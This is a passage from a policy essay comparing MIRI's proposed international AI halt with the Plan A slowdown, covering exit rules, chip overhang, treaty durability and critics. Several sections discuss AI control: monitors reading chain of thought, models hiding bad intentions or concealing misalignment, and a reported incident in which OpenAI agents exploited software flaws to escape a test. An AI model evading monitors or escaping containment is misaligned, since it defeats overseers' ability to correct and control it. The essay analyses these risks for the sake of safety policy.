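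Critics call these conditions vague, and governments could disagree about whether they had been met. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Negotiators could, for example, define consensus as a fall in that share to 5%. But during a halt, people who wanted to build stronger models would find other work, so the survey might then cover a smaller and more cautious field.

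A record of success is also hard to interpret. Even if an alignment method had passed every test, researchers would need about 300 independent successes to be 95% confident that it failed less than 1% of the time. Those tests would all be on systems too weak to take over, since a failure on a stronger one could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the central difficulty, because humanity would have to get the step to superintelligence right on its first try.

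### Who could lift the restrictions

An amendment to MIRI's agreement needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China alone could keep the halt in force. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt. The Council must hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties, but the text gives the conference no power to change anything.

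The Technical Body can change definitions and thresholds without an amendment unless the Council vetoes the change, and it can test new models trained within the limits to help it decide. It could therefore raise the training limits in small steps. Ending the halt altogether would require an amendment, because it would change the purpose of the articles.

Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it would equally protect limits the world no longer needed. A government that had fallen behind in AI might block a restart until it caught up. A restart would also become harder to approve as other powers joined the Council. If each member had an independent 80% chance of supporting a restart, two members would agree 64% of the time, but five would agree only 33% of the time.

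Negotiators could instead have the halt lapse unless the Council renewed it. But then one government could end the halt by refusing to renew it, which would be worse than one government prolonging it if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks. As long as both powers have a veto, the drafters have to choose between risking a halt that lasts too long and risking one that ends too early.

A state may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. However, it could not easily resume development by itself, because it would have to give up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving even harder. Each country could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular licences from several governments to keep running.

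Agreements of unlimited duration can end. Governments replaced the 1947 trade agreement GATT with the World Trade Organization, which took over its rules. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019. MIRI hopes a successor will replace its agreement, as happened with GATT, but its articles do much more to prevent a collapse than to bring about a successor.

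### Whether safety research could advance during the halt

On the forum LessWrong, a defender of the halt and an AI Futures Project author argued about whether MIRI has any exit plan. The defender thought an international body could judge whether to end the halt once researchers produced credible safety cases. People would know far more by then, the defender argued, so a detailed test written now would be mostly pretence.

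The AI Futures author answered that once the body started approving AI development, the world would more or less be following Plan A. The author would accept safety cases based on control, which means restricting and watching an AI closely enough that it could not do great harm even if it tried. The author mainly objected that MIRI's halt includes no effort to speed up practical safety research and would slow it considerably. Besides time, such research needs computing power, money, talented people, and capable AI systems to experiment on and to help with the work.

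Another participant replied that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it. An independent panel could check the request, and the body could commission a data centre. MIRI's text might allow this under its licences for projects above the Strict Threshold, but its examples are all narrow systems.

The halt would affect some kinds of safety research much more than others. Researchers could still study the models that already existed, the largest of which took about 500 times as much computation as the Strict Threshold allows. They could look for signs of deception inside those models and try modest repairs. But they could not train a new model of that size by a different method to see whether it turned out safer. If a method has to shape a model from the beginning, researchers might therefore never be able to build the track record that Scher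 and colleagues want to see.

Safety research can also undermine the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people studying existing models would learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they understood it well enough to align it. One of Plan A's authors likewise thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving AI methods along the way. If the division that sets the boundaries of restricted research bans such work, it delays the exit, but if it permits the work, the limits on chips and training become unsafe sooner. The agreement has no rule for making this choice, which seems a more serious gap than the lack of a date.

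The defender is right that nobody can today write the final test for ending the halt, but governments could agree now on who has to prove what, which experiments researchers may run to prove it, and who checks the results. The AI Futures proposal to train more capable systems for safety research would bring back some of the danger that the halt is meant to prevent.

### Waiting for smarter researchers

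Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary science relies too heavily on trial and error for a problem where the first serious error could kill everyone. They want researchers so intelligent that they would never expect a project to finish on time unless it would. They write that the technology to produce such researchers is already starting to become available.

At present it can do very little. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have their embryos' genes tested and choose one with a high score for traits linked to intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points over picking an embryo at random is roughly

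15 × z × √(r²/2),

where z is how far the best of the embryos should exceed their average (1.54 for ten embryos) and r² is the share of the differences in intelligence between people that the score explains. The formula halves r² because siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do. Published scores probably explain something like 5–10%, which gives a gain of about four or five points. Even a score that explained 50% would add only about 12.

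Much larger gains would probably require changing the genes themselves. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, but thousands of genetic variants each have a slight influence on intelligence. An editor would have to make many changes safely in one embryo, which nobody has tried. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one enthusiast thought reproductive technology was very likely to add 30 IQ points eventually and might well add 45 to 90.

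MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, cites the taboo on editing human embryos as a model for a taboo on AI research. But MIRI's preferred way to end the halt relies on human enhancement. If that requires editing embryos, scientists would have to abandon the taboo on editing while keeping the one on AI research.

Enhancing adults would be faster if it worked. A writer who posts as kman once argued that gene editing could significantly raise adult intelligence, but now calls that argument "very overly optimistic" and thinks the method needs breakthroughs in both editing and delivery to the brain. Others suggest connecting brains to computers, or running a detailed copy of a brain as software. One of Plan A's authors doubts that brain implants will raise intelligence by anything like 45 points. Copying a brain may require mapping its wiring, which Scher and colleagues list among the fields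 they might have to restrict.

A child conceived in 2027 with today's methods would turn 25 in about 2052, and the gain would be too small to matter much. If scientists needed 20 years to develop a technique that produced large gains, the first researchers to benefit from it would start work in the early 2070s.

The halt might not last that long. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one of Plan A's authors put the chance that its deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50%. The deal begins around 2029 in the scenario, so if that rate held steady, a similar deal would have about a 15% chance of surviving 30 years intact and a 6% chance of surviving 45. These figures are only a rough guide, because MIRI's halt is different and agreements may become sturdier as they age. But anyone who relies on augmentation has to explain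 why the halt would be much more durable than Plan A's deal.

More intelligent people might not be more careful. One of Plan A's authors points out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and worries that enhanced children would race faster. A commenter replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop such a race. Yudkowsky and Soares would need only a small group of exceptional researchers, not a whole enhanced generation, so some practical objections to mass enhancement do not apply. The group would still have to persuade governments run by less intelligent people to trust its conclusions.

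### The chips waiting at the restart

Factories would keep making AI chips during the halt, and critics fear that the accumulated stock would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. They call this a compute overhang, or "dry tinder". The AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could perform about 2×10^29 FLOP in 100 days at half speed, 380 times as much as the largest training runs of that year. No developer could link them all, but a government that controlled a tenth of them could still carry out a training run far larger than any before.

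The stock of chips at the restart would depend on the Council's cap on production. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, it would be 38 times as large after 20 years. One commenter on Plan A suggests that chips wear out after about five years of heavy use. If so, and if the Council held yearly production constant, the stock would level off at about five years' production.

The two governments could control the pace of a planned ending. If they tripled the Strict Threshold each year, developers would need nearly six years to get back to the largest training runs of 2025. The defender of the halt argued on LessWrong that a government able to choose a gradual restart now could also choose one after 30 years.

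The halt could also end unplanned, if the agreement collapsed. A commenter on Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* lists possible causes, including elections, the deaths of leaders, shifts in power between countries, and improvements in software that make cheating easier to hide. Countries might then rush through the remaining stages of AI development and face as much risk as if there had been no halt. Better alignment methods would reduce that risk, if researchers had developed them during the halt.

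Plan A is meant to prevent a rush by placing data centres where each country could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat is not credible. If the United States started racing and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and the economic damage would be immediate and enormous. The Americans could also have copied their models elsewhere first, so China would not improve its position in the race. The same objection applies to the switches that Scher and colleagues suggest, if each side could respond by using its own.

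Destroying chips and factories, as some critics want, would slow a restart if the agreement collapsed. A commenter on the Plan A scenario estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to return to the frontier and could use that time to revive the agreement. One of the scenario's authors thought destruction might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that by 2040, talks on a safe restart could be going nowhere while a secret project with 100,000 chips had made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient.

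### Whether a temporary halt would become permanent

Temporary bans have sometimes outlasted their original purpose. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling from 1986 and promised to reconsider the pause by 1990. In 1994 it accepted a method its scientists had developed for setting safe catch limits, but it has never used the method to allow commercial whaling. Lifting the pause requires three quarters of the votes, and many members now oppose whaling on principle. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

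Biologists ended a pause much sooner. In 1974 leading researchers called for a stop to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and early the next year the Asilomar conference agreed on terms for resuming most of them. Biologists could run the experiments in sealed laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside, and they relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. MIRI's halt has even stricter voting rules than those on whaling, and researchers have no equally convincing way to contain a superintelligence while they study it. Officials would also have reason to delay a restart, since the public would blame them for a disaster that followed it but would hardly notice benefits that the halt had prevented.

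Some supporters would accept a very long wait. One commenter on Plan A hopes that in a century the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are now, and would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development then. Others say that progress in other fields could continue even during an indefinite halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a permanent halt. They think humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They also doubt that a permanent halt is achievable, because with enough time researchers would probably find much more efficient methods, or someone would get around the ban. If they are right, a halt that governments refuse to lift is more likely to end when somebody breaks it than to last forever. The world would then suffer the losses from a long delay and still face the danger of an unplanned restart.

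### If a secret project seemed close

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose the secret project has a chance s of succeeding despite sanctions and sabotage, and that its superintelligence would kill everyone with probability d. A rushed project of the leaders' own would kill everyone with probability c. If their project would finish first and prevent the other, restarting reduces the risk of extinction only when

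s × d > c.

With d at 90% and c at 60%, leaders should restart only if they think the secret project has more than a 67% chance of success. If safety research during the halt had brought c down to 30%, that threshold would fall to 33%. Research that makes a restart less dangerous therefore makes leaders more willing to abandon the halt. If any rushed project is about equally likely to kill everyone, as MIRI tends to think, restarting makes sense only when the secret project is almost certain to succeed. Otherwise, leaders should keep trying to stop it.

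Leaders who feared a rival's victory as much as extinction would restart sooner than this calculation implies. They would also have to act on incomplete intelligence, so a false alarm could end the halt just as a real project could. The agreement sets out in some detail when a government may attack a suspected project, but it gives no guidance on when to abandon the halt.

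## What defenders and critics say would change their minds

Some of the closest critics of MIRI's halt also want to stop the race to superintelligence, and their main alternative is Plan A. The AI Futures Project also describes a full shutdown, Plan S, which one of Plan A's authors said "might even be better than Plan A". The version of Plan S its authors prefer would last at least three to five years, after which AI would advance again, more slowly than under Plan A. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, though he doubts it would work as written.

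### What Plan A would allow and MIRI would forbid

Both plans begin with a deal in which the United States and China locate and inspect each other's chips, and both forbid a race to superintelligence. They differ on what people may do with the chips afterwards.

Under Plan A, existing companies keep training stronger models in monitored data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on the models' capabilities and raise it together. After about five years, AI matches top human experts, and the governments pause there. In the scenario, people need about five more years to become confident enough in alignment to build superintelligence.

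| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger general models | Prohibited | Allowed up to top-expert level, then paused |
| Research on better training methods | Banned, along with publishing or teaching it | Slowed by regulators, but companies must publish it |
| AI that helps with alignment research | Existing models and small new ones | Billions of expert-level systems |
| The world's stock of AI chips | The Council can cap production | Grows, at sites a rival could destroy |
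| Economic growth | Existing AI keeps spreading | Output could double every year |
| Planned length | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment is harder |

Companies would publish how they design and train their models but keep the weights and their customers' conversations private. The authors expect this to discourage research on new methods, since rivals could copy the results. One of them has since accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

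Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the Plan A project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and people live on a dividend from the AI economy. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. MIRI's halt would leave daily life much closer to what it is now.

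### How likely a careful attempt is to succeed

Most supporters of Plan A think humanity would have a good chance if governments made a serious, good-faith effort, while most defenders of the halt expect such an effort to fail. Both camps treat this disagreement as decisive.

One of Plan A's authors says the key question is how much each extra year of delay improves the odds of solving alignment. The author expects large gains from years or decades of delay, and says a person would have to believe a very strong version of "current plans are doomed" to give up Plan A. The group has been surveying the thinkers it most respects on this question. The survey could show where the camps' expectations differ, but it is unlikely to settle who is right because it collects opinions from people the group chose.

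Kokotajlo, Plan A's leading author, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so Plan A fails their standard on his estimate. Kokotajlo accepts the risk because he thinks every alternative is worse. The two sides could agree on how dangerous Plan A is and still disagree about whether to adopt it, if they disagreed about how well a halt would work.

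Soares is pessimistic because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably "converge on wrong answers". He thinks an honest research programme would conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would probably ignore this conclusion and continue. But he does not consider the attempt completely fatal, because he can imagine an unusually competent and lucky humanity noticing the warnings during Plan A and switching to a full halt.

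His prediction is partly testable. If governments following Plan A found that their methods were failing and stopped for as long as necessary, he would have been too pessimistic about how people respond to warnings. He also predicts that researchers would be confident and wrong, which is much harder to test because nobody would know until they had built a superintelligence.

### Whether AI could do the safety research

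Plan A depends on getting useful research from AI systems that people do not fully trust. Its safety case for expert-level AI is based mainly on control. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams would keep trying to break the defences.

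The monitors would also read each model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Alexander expects companies to keep this text readable once they no longer have to race. One supporter of the halt doubts that dozens of companies would all do so year after year.

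Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. They think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that systems strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be either aligned already or controlled well enough that people could get honest work from them anyway. Scher and colleagues find each of these unlikely and think it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either. They note that OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to automate alignment research.

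Kokotajlo also worries that a capable, misaligned system might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so ordinary testing could miss the problem. He thinks human researchers working alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, would solve it in a few years. In his view, then, giving up stronger AI means giving up most of the workforce that could solve alignment.

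In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models were doing a growing share of AI research, which makes it harder to argue that AI will be too weak to help with alignment research. But the companies measured AI research in general, and in much of that work a researcher can run a new method and see whether the model improves. Nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence this way, and even a billion AI researchers would be little use if people could not tell their good answers from their bad ones.

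The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about whether AI agents can be controlled, because OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their test. Supporters of Plan A can fairly answer that OpenAI was in a race and had not built anything like the defences Alexander describes. They would also pause at a lower level if control failed. This makes their plan more flexible than critics sometimes allow, provided the failure is visible and small enough to survive.

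A useful experiment would be to hide a known fault in a model and ask AI systems working as researchers to find and repair it. If they repeatedly missed the fault but convinced their human supervisors it was fixed, Soares's fear would look well founded. If they succeeded, and supervisors could reliably spot any failures, MIRI would have less reason to dismiss their help. Either result would be limited evidence, because the model tested would be weaker than the ones that matter most.

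### Whether the agreement would last

Plan A gives the risk of collapse as the main reason to prefer it to a halt. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, puts the chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites an estimate by Lifland and his co-authors of about 48% over ten years. Alexander cites mixed precedents. The START and New START arms agreements together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

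Lifland argues that if the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would at least have produced useful research from better AI systems, while a halt would have gained little except time. He guesses that a halt would also be more likely to collapse, because stronger AI could help invent ways to keep an agreement stable, though he admits that rapid AI progress could also destabilise it. A supporter of the halt thinks rapid progress is more likely to destabilise an agreement, since "no new training" is an obvious place to stop and Plan A has to move past it.

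A made-up example shows how this dispute interacts with the one about AI research. Suppose any agreement has a 48% chance of failing in each decade. Plan A would then have a 52% chance of lasting its full ten years, and a 30-year halt would have a 14% chance of lasting. Suppose also that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence if its plan runs to the end. That chance falls to 30% if a halt collapses into a race, but only to 50% if Plan A collapses, because AI has already done some of the safety work.

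| Assumption | Chance of surviving under Plan A | Under a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 71% | 38% |
| Control of expert-level AI also has a 25% chance of failing fatally | 53% | 38% |
| The halt has an 80% chance of lasting 30 years | 71% | 78% |
| AI's safety research is convincing but wrong | 30% | 38% |

In the last row, Plan A leaves people no safer than a race would, whether or not the deal lasts. So someone who agrees with Soares about AI research should prefer the halt even if they expect it to collapse. Stability decides the choice mainly for people who think the AI's help would be worth having.

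Lifland says that if the risk of collapse were very low, he would consider the two plans close in value, with the halt possibly better. Even then, he would want governments to aim for superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

A supporter of the halt also named two things that would make Plan A look safer: a large reduction in US government corruption after the 2028 election, and AI tools improving public judgement, as Plan A expects them to. People could observe both before anyone had to choose between the plans, so this is one of the few parts of the argument that events might settle soon.

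### China and the politics of a full halt

Some people in these debates care a great deal whether China or a democracy builds the first superintelligence. One of Plan A's authors thinks it would be worse if China did, but does not treat this as central and would make concessions to China if doing so made alignment more likely to succeed. MIRI has even less reason to treat the question as decisive, because it expects a superintelligence built soon to escape human control no matter who builds it. The question matters most to people who expect alignment to work, since the builder could then use the superintelligence.

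The American lead in AI also affects what each government would sign. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Yishan, a commentator, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that preserved American superiority. Another commentator, Prakash, expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. Both Plan A and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues ask the United States to give up its lead. Under Plan A, published research would help Chinese companies catch up, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of the lead among the costs of their agreement. If Yishan and Prakash are both right, neither plan has terms that both countries would accept.

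Defenders and critics disagree less than one might expect about whether a halt is politically harder than a slowdown. Plan A gave the difficulty of winning support as one reason for not recommending a shutdown. But one co-author says this reason is not decisive and may not be true, because a shutdown would appeal to people who dislike technology, while Plan A would automate much of the economy. A defender of the halt argues that governments able to carry out all of Plan A could probably manage the two or three further steps to a halt. The September CBS poll gives some support to Plan A's original view that a shutdown would struggle to win support, since most respondents wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop.

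Supporters of the halt also argue that it would be easier to run than Plan A. "Don't train new models" is a simple rule, whereas Plan A would require officials to keep deciding which models and methods were safe. A critic on LessWrong imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to work out why an Indian company's new model seemed subtly smarter. In this scenario, 50 of the staff had joined because they were concerned about an ocean data centre harming fish, and other companies had copied the method by the time the regulator persuaded the president to act. The critic doubted that such a system could slow research by more than half.

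This worry about Plan A is reasonable, but it also applies to MIRI's proposal. The division that defines restricted research would also have to judge new methods, and could be just as slow and distracted. The halt is simpler only for large training runs, which inspectors can measure.

### Critics who reject the premise

Many critics do not think governments face this choice. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A so implausible that he struggles to respond to it. He describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. He says each side can hardly believe the other is serious.

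The technology writer Ramez Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast AI progress combined with a risk of losing control and a plausible reason to think AI would act against people. He would also need a believable model in which AI improves itself rapidly through better software alone. He thinks such self-improvement is improbable because each further gain in AI takes far more computing power than the last. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that believable models of this already exist and that, in his experience, critics who ask for this kind of evidence are never satisfied. He may be right about some critics, but his reply does not answer Naam's argument about diminishing returns.

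Better verification would not make a halt acceptable to Naam, since it would only make the restrictions he opposes harder to evade. He thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and limit government searches, and he calls the threat it addresses "made up". He does favour more safety work, transparency and outside audits, which he can support without believing that superintelligence is close.

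The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe if AI development had stopped in 2023. He wants a clear account of the risks and the solutions before governments make large sacrifices. Mowshowitz objects that this requirement rules out buying time to find the solutions. Tabarrok's question is still difficult for MIRI, because researchers may need to see stronger models to learn how to make them safe. The question is less of a problem for Plan A, which would let researchers build such models.

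Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He would oppose Plan A if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be much closer to supporting it if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He suggests that the two sides try to agree now on which events would make a slowdown or pause more legitimate, such as AI-assisted super-pandemics or unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept this because they don't expect those events to happen.

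Mowshowitz likes the idea of Buterin's triggers but doubts that anyone would honour an agreement based on them, since developers have already passed many supposed red lines. The triggers would also suit MIRI poorly, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and a misaligned AI might give no warning as clear as mass unemployment. The triggers would be more useful to MIRI if they included earlier signs, such as AI systems doing most AI research without supervision.

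### Which objections survive under each view of the risk

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of Plan A, separates reasons to think the plan would fail on its own terms from reasons to think it would destroy things the reviewer values. The same distinction is useful for assessing MIRI's proposed halt. The table's middle columns cover two extreme views, one that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone and the other that the danger is tiny or very distant.

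| Objection | If MIRI is right about the risk | If the danger is tiny or distant | Does it also apply to Plan A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China or another state would refuse or cheat | Survives, and is among the most serious | Hardly matters | Yes |
| Better methods would make the chip limits too loose | Survives | Hardly matters | Partly; monitored projects are meant to stay ahead of secret ones |
| The halt needs intrusive surveillance | Survives as a cost to reduce | Enough to reject the halt | Yes for chips, much less for research |
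| People would lose growth and medical treatments | Mostly fails | Enough to reject the halt | Much less, if its growth forecasts are right |
| Nobody has agreed how the halt would end | Survives, because it could end in another race | Survives, because the losses could become permanent | Partly; it describes a path but not a settled test |
| The agreement leaves too many chips in place | Survives | Fails | Yes, and more strongly because the stock grows |

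If MIRI is right about extinction, the objections that remain are mostly about whether the halt would work. They are reasons to improve the agreement or look for a better one, and seldom reasons to keep racing. The exception is the claim that a failed halt would leave the world worse off than no halt, for example because countries would restart with many more chips and little new safety research. Plan A's supporters worry about this more than most critics do, and someone could share the worry while accepting everything MIRI says about extinction.

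Several of these problems are at least as bad for Plan A. For example, Forethought points out that Plan A's threat to destroy a defector's data centres would be harder to carry out once a third power caught up. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the others, the United States would have to trust China to help disable them all. MIRI's halt, if it held, would keep third parties from catching up.

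Friedman objects that a plan cannot "stress-test" a policy while assuming the political change the policy needs. By his account, Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. The same objection applies to MIRI's claim that leaders who understood the danger would agree to stop. Neither Plan A nor MIRI explains how leaders would come to understand the danger.

Many people's views fall between the two extremes. For someone who puts the risk of extinction near 10%, the medical losses from waiting still matter, since on the narrowest count removing that risk justified at most 14 years of delay. The risk is also large enough for cheating and leaks to matter. Such a person has to take every objection in the table seriously, and has more reason than either MIRI or Naam to care how long the halt would last.
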